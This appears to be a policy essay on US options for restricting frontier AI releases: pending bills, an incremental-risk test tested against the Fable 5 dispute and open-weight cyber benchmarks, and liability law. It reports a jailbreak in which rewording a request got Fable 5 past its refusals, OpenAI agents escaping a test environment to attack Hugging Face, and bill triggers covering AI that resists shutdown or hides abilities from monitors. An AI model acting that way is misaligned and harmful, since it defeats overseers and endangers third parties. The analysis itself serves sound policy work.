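In the other version, Congress would create the power and limit it by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a time limit and court review. Anthropic backed such a law in its June 12 statement, which went further than Amodei had in 2025. He had then urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a fairer process by June 2026, but such a law would also let the government block its future models.

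Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), published the week Trump signed the executive order, argues for compulsory review, at least for cyber capabilities. Its main argument is that a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that is reckless, controlled by a foreign adversary or tired of cooperating. It also argues that cybersecurity is the best place to start because the tests are relatively objective, since they check whether a model can exploit a real flaw. The order had already told the agencies to develop such tests, so the essay concludes that only the political will to make the review binding was missing.

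The point about unwilling developers is hard to rebut, but the one about testing is weaker because a regulator can't tell from a successful attack on one test machine how much damage the model could do or where to set the threshold. The essay also doesn't specify what should happen to a model that crosses the threshold.

The Center for American Progress asks for a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It wants these protections to cover open-weight models too, and to apply whatever legal authority the government uses. A careful new law would achieve little if officials could keep sending letters under an older one.

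### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three bills that would let officials stop a model. Congress has passed none of them, and any it doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will expire.

Two bipartisan bills from 2026 are in the U.S. House of Representatives. The *FRONTIER Act* comes from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), and the *AI Kill Switch Act* comes from Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas). Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) propose a much broader law, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

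| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already occurred | Capabilities that match or exceed human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
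| How long it lasts | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No fixed limit | Permanent for superintelligence |
| Appeal | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court | Petition to the secretary, then a federal appeals court | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Status | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Unveiled September 23, 2026 |

#### The FRONTIER Act

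This bill comes closest to putting the argument into law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The trigger is a forecast of harm, for which the model's capability is evidence.

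The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The risk therefore has to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could apparently be years away.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decided there was no time. A final order would need written reasons and a factual basis. Either order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and could be limited to certain users or to versions without specified safeguards. The secretary could have used such an order to keep an unfiltered model from the public while leaving a filtered one available.

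Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire licensed outside assessors. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

A developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order. The secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary chose, would run the hearing. Courts could overturn a final order if it were arbitrary or unlawful, but until the secretary issued one, they could hear only constitutional claims against the provisional order. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so under these rules Anthropic might have had its product back before any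 judge could consider whether the order was justified.

The FRONTIER Act also gives the government less guidance than a law with fully published criteria would. Before issuing a final order, the secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods for doing so. The emergency section does not require the department to publish any.

Its exclusivity clause is meant to stop officials from going around the process. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except under this section. However, the clause covers only restrictions made for that reason. Lutnick's June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain Anthropic's models, and a future secretary might argue that this is a different reason, so the clause doesn't apply. The Center for American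 Progress demands protections under any legal authority, which would close that gap.

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. It was still in committee in September.

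#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The second bill would require large AI companies to maintain the means to slow down, restrict or shut off their systems. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. The secretary of homeland security could issue an order only after determining that an incident had occurred. This makes the bill's text narrower than the description in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), which sounds like a capability-based rule because it refers to a power to shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

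These incidents include a system resisting a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitors or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Many of these incidents could happen without hurting anyone, so the bill would allow action before a disaster, but only after the system had done something wrong. The bill would probably not have covered Amazon's report about Fable 5, because a user was directing the model and the bill excludes behaviour during structured testing.

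A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey the order meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill defines covered companies as those that offer a system through a hosted or similar service. A developer that only published weights would probably fall outside this definition, although the department could change it. A kill switch works for models that the developer can shut down, so the bill does little about models that no one can withdraw after release.

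#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's proposal has the clearest capability trigger of the three. A system would count as superintelligent if it had the banned capabilities or could "easily be modified" to have them, so adding a filter might not exempt it from the ban. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

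Developers would have to pause work on other advanced systems until the new department had written safety rules. They would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". If the department refused a release, the developer could probably sue under general administrative law, unless the bill ruled that out.

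The precursor list is hard to defend as a way of identifying future systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the listed traits. If so, the bill would prohibit existing products as well as the superintelligence in its title. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the plan when its sponsors first announced it, though he has long supported a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. He objected that the ban would be permanent and that the United States would adopt it alone. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not they were reached.

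Cappelletti (2026) reported that some employees of leading AI companies supported Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### The comparison with medicines

The United States already requires approval before release for new drugs, which a company generally can't sell until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence that they are safe and effective for a stated use. In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security.

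Drug regulation shows that a government can require proof of safety before anyone has been hurt, and that a large industry can operate under such a rule. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on who has to prove what. A drug stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. Sanders and Casar would treat advanced AI similarly, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the secretary found a reason to stop it.

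But a drug is a fixed compound that scientists can test, while an AI model's behaviour changes with fine-tuning, prompting and the systems it connects to. The Just Security essay acknowledges this and therefore limits its proposal to cyber capabilities. A general-purpose model also has no single stated use for a regulator to approve.

Drug trials mostly measure what happens to the patients who take the drug. The harm from a hacking model falls on people other than its users and depends on what criminals choose to do with it, so a trial can't measure it in advance. Developers also can't retrieve published weights, whereas a drug company can stop selling a harmful pill and ask pharmacies to return their stock. This makes the case for checking open-weight models before release stronger in one respect than the case for checking medicines, even though the available tests are much worse.

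## The case for restricting only what a model adds

Under the incremental-risk test, a government should restrict a release only if the model materially extends what an adversary could already do. A dangerous model may add little risk if, for example, attackers can already download a tool that finds the same software flaws. Blocking the model would then prevent few attacks and keep it from honest users.

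Anyone who applies this test has to decide what to compare the model with. A narrow baseline includes only tools that nobody can withdraw, such as open-weight models. A broad one also includes hosted models, search engines and experts for hire, which makes any new model seem to add less.

### From open weights to export controls

The test was prominent in a 2024 debate about whether the US government should restrict open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), proposed judging such models by their "marginal risk", another name for incremental risk. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

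NTIA reached a similar view later that year. It found too little evidence on marginal risk to conclude either that restricting open weights was justified or that it never would be. It suggested that the government consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. This test is more permissive than asking only what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, because a model that helps attackers a little and defenders a lot would pass.

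NTIA also suggested a way to anticipate risks. Closed models usually gain a capability first, so officials could track how long open-weight models take to catch up, a period NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

In June 2026 Hoefer applied the same idea to export controls on hosted models. He contrasted the incremental-risk test with one triggered by any sensitive capability, even one that other models already have. The incremental-risk test would keep controls rare and focused on new capabilities. Hoefer argued in its favor that controlling a widely available capability puts a real burden on American companies and their allies while denying little to a determined adversary. He didn't choose between the tests, but he objected that officials were choosing implicitly, one enforcement action at a time.

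### Fable 5 as a test case

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic tried other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Many weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

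Anthropic showed the report to the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who describes Amazon's method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris argues that no developer can remove this ability without making a model worse at repairing software.

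She was less reassuring in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, where she said that the researchers were trying to get past Fable 5's guardrails and that someone could turn the test scripts into code demonstrating an attack. Both accounts can be true, because a request that is routine for a defender can still produce something useful to an attacker.

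Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticising. Her warning about the downsides of a fix was at least partly right. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

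More than 100 security leaders and experts signed the open letter against the restrictions, according to SC Media. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort. The signatories said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi K2.7 could do what had alarmed the government, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) reports that they wanted officials to consult industry and academia, make rules through a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems and restrict no more than necessary.

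The letter also complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that other models could do the same things. If Fable 5 was no better than GPT-5.5 at security work, defenders lost little, and if it was better, a good enough jailbreak might give attackers the same advantage. The signatories answered that Fable 5's protections kept it from offensive use, so it would help defenders more. But they also recalled that security professionals had joked on launch day about how aggressive those protections were.

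### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic's results suggest that the jailbreak in Amazon's report gave users little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the results don't cover everything Mythos 5 can do, and Anthropic describes that model as more effective than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. On this evidence, a government using the incremental-risk test in June could have restricted Mythos 5 and left Fable 5 on the market.

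However, Fable 5 is the same model behind filters, so the danger it adds depends on how much a jailbreak could unlock. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's own documentation for the model. In it, Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A regulator would still have to decide whether to judge Fable 5 by what known jailbreaks had unlocked or by what a better one might unlock.

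The flaws were also easy cases. Anthropic called them "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" in its first statement, quoted by DIGIT. The comparison began with flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's samples, so it couldn't show whether Fable 5 would find others that weaker models miss. But Stamos said nobody could hand Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, which suggests that the filtered model was limited on large codebases too.

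How reliably a model can complete a task matters, as well as whether it can do so at all. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. A comparison based only on whether a model can complete the attack would treat all three as equal.

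A lower price also helps an attacker, even if the cheaper model can do nothing new. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the average cost at $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. The same budget would therefore buy about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

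Anthropic ran its comparison while trying to get two products back on sale, and it chose which models to include. Its announcement gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work without Amazon's report, and in mid-June Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the field. A jailbreak would count as less severe if it unlocked only what was already available. Anthropic is drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score a jailbreak partly on its "capability gain" over existing tools. CNAS's version would handle the conflict of interest better because government testers would run the comparison.

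### What open-weight models can do

Hosted models are an unstable baseline, because the US government could restrict GPT-5.5 much as it restricted Fable 5. Open-weight models are a better guide to which capabilities attackers will keep whatever the government does.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Other estimates are somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber tests and the later GLM-5.3. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

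A few months can make a large difference. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. They turned off the US models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The US models' average ExploitBench score comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

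| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in early November. It solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't advance the hacking abilities of freely available models. A version trained with that material scored 90.5%, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

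Moonshot had roughly applied the incremental-risk test to its own model, which passed by the company's measure because people could already get a slightly better one. AISI's results suggest otherwise. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the model as the first open-weight one to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. So whether a model adds anything can depend on which test a regulator uses.

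The December result also supports Moussouris's prediction in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos "within months". Moonshot published the weights about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. A restriction justified in June because Mythos 5 added so much would have been much harder to justify by late December.

By then the best closed models had moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose launch the government had asked OpenAI to limit in June, never broke in. Under the incremental-risk test, officials would now have a better case for restricting an unfiltered GPT-6 Astra than an unfiltered Mythos 5.

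### A Chinese reference line

On July 13, 2026, the Washington Post reported that the US government and AI companies were discussing a way to use leading Chinese open models as a reference point for American ones. An American open-weight model that didn't exceed the Chinese ones might get a simpler review. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* notes that the Post's report relied on one anonymous source and that no draft policy or White House confirmation supported it. It was also unclear whether officials would compare hacking, programming or overall ability. Some retellings described the idea as a ban on American models that surpass Chinese ones, which goes well beyond the evidence.

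Such a line would give the incremental-risk test a baseline that officials could download and examine. It would also let Chinese companies' release decisions affect how closely American officials review American models. For example, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its cyber risk. That delay would have kept the baseline lower for American developers too.

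A single reference line could also hide important differences. An American model might match the best Chinese one overall but be much better at biology, or it might be equally capable but more reliable and easier to use. The line is therefore more useful for deciding which models need a closer look than for guaranteeing that those below it are harmless.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Suppose each new model is only slightly better than the one before. Every release passes the incremental-risk test, but after ten releases attackers have abilities that the government would never have allowed in a single step.

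A test that examines releases one at a time is poorly suited to harm that builds up across many models. Something like this build-up has happened in cybersecurity, though quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the security company Irregular's test of long attacks. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 has since done so too. In October there was a wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize", although he also thought the strain on security teams looked like the system working.

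Defenders of the test can reply that progress also comes in jumps, which the test would catch. AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest advances in cyber ability it had seen. Defenders can also point out that if ten models are already in circulation, blocking an eleventh does nothing about those ten.

The second reply is right about the eleventh model but doesn't help with the earlier ones. A government could instead fix the baseline, for instance by comparing every new model with what attackers had in January 2026. But eventually nearly every new model would exceed that baseline, including those that add nothing to the free models already available, and the test would become an ordinary capability threshold. Moving the baseline only as defenders adapt would fit the purpose better, though someone would then have to measure how well hospitals, banks and power companies had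 adapted.

### Whether regulators can know in time

Hoefer takes seriously the objection that proof of a new danger may come too late. But the incremental-risk test doesn't require anyone to wait for an attack, because testers can compare models before release. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it as a hosted model and four days before the company's planned deadline for releasing the weights. Although the assessment was preliminary and based its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on one benchmark, it shows that a useful comparison is possible between hosting a model and releasing its weights. A law could require developers to leave time for such a comparison, although the two institutes had no power to make a Chinese company wait.

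It is harder to decide what to do when the results are unclear. If the government has to prove that a model adds danger, doubtful models will be released, but if developers have to prove that their models add none, useful ones may be delayed indefinitely. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the government for most hosted models, because it can restrict them later, and on the developer for powerful open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

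Regulators also have to know what else is available. In 2024 NTIA said that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks from these models. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that government testers can now compare leading models within days, at least in cybersecurity. They know much less about what adversaries hold in private. Stamos told Axios that the Chinese were "using and stockpiling" software vulnerabilities. If a foreign intelligence service already has tools as good as a new American model, restricting that model denies the service less than public tests suggest. The officials most likely to know would rely on secret intelligence, which developers and outside experts couldn't check.

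## The case for punishing harmful acts

A government that restricts releases has to decide what the public may use, sometimes on evidence that nobody outside government can check. Some critics of the June interventions reject such restrictions altogether. They would leave models on the market and punish the people and companies that use them to do harm.

Two of these critics are Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argued that even people who dislike Anthropic's views on regulation had no reason to celebrate the takedown. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes their prediction that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". They compared the threat to a sword hanging over every lab, with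 no sign of when or why it might fall.

Thierer has long defended "permissionless innovation". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as letting people experiment freely unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. The Advocates' *Freedom First* describes the method as finding the harm and the responsible party, applying the existing law and making the penalty proportionate. For example, fraud law already covers a swindler who uses AI, and employment law covers a hiring tool that discriminates.

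### Why leave the model alone

Anyone can read a criminal statute before acting, and it binds every company. Lutnick's June letter bound only Anthropic and cited no published test that the company could have checked beforehand. A prosecutor also has to prove a case before a court can punish anyone, whereas Anthropic lost two products within hours. And if the law punishes only the thief who uses a model to steal from a bank, the bank's engineers can keep using that model to repair the bank's software.

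These advantages are clearest in criminal law. Civil liability often depends on whether a company took "reasonable care", and a developer may not learn what that means until a court decides. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts' mistakes make such lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages innovation. They propose setting safety standards in advance and lowering penalties, or in some cases removing liability, for firms that comply. A developer might therefore prefer a clear safety rule to years of uncertain litigation.

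Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), argue that rules about use can burden developers as much as rules about models, because customers who face high compliance costs buy less AI. But their examples, the EU's AI Act and similar state bills, impose new duties on users, so the objection is much weaker against prosecuting fraud under existing law.

Some people who distrust licensing still think capability matters. Kristian Stout welcomed the June 2 executive order's rejection of mandatory licences and its emphasis on using AI for cyber defence. But in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he said that good policy takes account of capabilities and access at the frontier. He warned that the voluntary review could "grow teeth later". Before the end of June, OpenAI was sharing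 customers' names with the government before giving those customers GPT-5.6.

### What the government or a victim must prove

The first three rows of the table below are the federal criminal statutes that Section 4 of the order names. The other rows are civil laws that governments or victims can use against a developer.

| Law | What the government or victim must prove |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030) | Typically, that the defendant intentionally entered a computer without authorisation and obtained information, or knowingly sent code to damage it |
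| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | A scheme to get money or property by deception, intent to defraud, and an electronic message across state or national borders |
| Identity fraud (18 U.S.C. 1028) | Knowing misuse of false identity documents or another person's identifying details |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm resulting from that failure |
| Product liability | A defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings, and harm resulting from the defect |
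| Consumer-protection law | Usually, a misleading claim that matters to consumers, or a practice whose serious harm they can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh |

Conviction under the criminal statutes requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil plaintiffs generally need to show only that their case is more likely true than not.

The criminal statutes cover a thief who tells a model to break into a bank, but they are hard to apply when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, breaks in without anyone telling it to. Prosecutors may find nobody who intended the break-in. Developers are also hard to convict as accomplices, because an accomplice has to intend to help the crime, and selling a general-purpose tool that some customers misuse is not enough to show that. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets some victims sue, but not for negligent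 software design.

Victims who want compensation from a developer therefore rely mainly on negligence and product liability. Many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which cyberattacks often cause. Courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. Victims also have to show that the developer's failure caused the harm. If the attacker could have done the same with a free model, the developer can argue that better safeguards would have changed nothing. A jury could then have to decide how much the model added to what the attacker could already do, an issue that also divides supporters of release restrictions.

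Consumer-protection law avoids some of these problems. If a company promises constant monitoring and doesn't provide it, the government can act against the false promise without first proving who caused a hack.

### Current cases against developers

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had already escaped.

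The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of that size. The total could be far larger if the court counted each user whom OpenAI misled as a violation.

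Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesman also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His objection shows that a general law doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because officials still choose whom to sue. But OpenAI can contest the evidence before a judge, who has yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

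The case also favours conduct-based rules because the agents ran on experimental models inside OpenAI's own research environment. A ban on releasing those models would not have prevented the attack. A law against careless testing covers such an attack whether or not the company ever releases the model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, is at an earlier stage. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Civil investigative demands work much like subpoenas. They gather evidence and don't accuse a company of breaking the law.

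Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, are using conduct law to seek a much larger restriction than the government imposed in June. On November 12 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Like Bonta, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices they call unlawful:

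- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that equals or far exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The fourth practice involves a harmful act, but the second and fifth depend largely on what a system can do. If the groups won the order they want, a court would be using a law about business conduct to impose a ban based on capability. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

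Florida sued OpenAI on June 1. The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT users and others, and its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would resume only with more safeguards. A lawsuit can evidently affect development before anyone has proved anything in court, which weakens the claim that conduct law always requires proof first.

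### Shavell's test

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares making people pay for the harm they cause with regulating safety beforehand in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He considers four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct controls.

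#### Who knows more about the risk

Suppose a developer spends *x* on safeguards, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes the total of safeguard costs and expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. A developer that can pay in full therefore faces the same total and has a reason to choose that level of care, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents*. The court needs to know only the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, the more common rule, the court also has to work out how much care was appropriate.

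The case for liability is stronger where developers understand the risk better than officials do. In an AI-assisted cyberattack, the developer knows its model and filters, a hospital knows which of its machines are out of date, and an intelligence agency may know what foreign hackers are planning. Developers can also miss what their own systems are doing. OpenAI maintains that it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

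#### Whether the injurer can pay

A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who treats an accident costing $100,000 as if it cost $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it stands to lose only those assets.

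Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model that criminals could use in a single attack costing other people $10 billion. The chance of that attack is 4% without extra safeguards and 1% with them. The safeguards cost $150 million and reduce expected harm by $300 million (3% of $10 billion), so they are worth buying.

But suppose the developer has only $2 billion to pay damages. Under strict liability, the safeguards reduce its expected payments by just $60 million (3% of $2 billion). The developer loses 80% of its incentive to take care, and it saves money by leaving the safeguards out.

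Negligence gives the developer a somewhat stronger incentive to buy the safeguards. If courts treat the safeguards as reasonable care, a developer that buys them owes nothing even if the attack happens, so buying them removes the whole 4% risk of paying damages instead of reducing it to 1%. The table is based on the assumption that courts always identify the developer and judge its care correctly.

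| Money available to pay damages | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Does it buy the $150 million safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $60 million | $80 million | No |
| $4 billion | $120 million | $160 million | Only under negligence |
| $10 billion | $300 million | $400 million | Yes |

A negligence rule has a different weakness. A developer that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for harm from the remaining 1% risk, so it may release more models than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

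Insurance may not cover the harm that exceeds a developer's assets. A developer with $2 billion in assets that bought $10 billion of cover would spend four-fifths of its premium insuring against losses it would never have paid itself. Shavell shows that firms in this position may rationally buy too little insurance or none. Google or Meta could pay for $10 billion in damage from an attack, but a small company that publishes a powerful open-weight model probably couldn't.

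The criminals who carry out the attack usually have even less money. Prison can deter people who can't pay damages, which is one reason to combine civil and criminal law. But it can deter them only if the police can catch them.

#### Whether the injurer can escape suit

Cyberattackers can hide their identity or work from countries that won't extradite them. A developer may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can tell which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran it on a private machine. Some incidents stay hidden for months. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* gives as examples a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light only after the Hugging Face attack.

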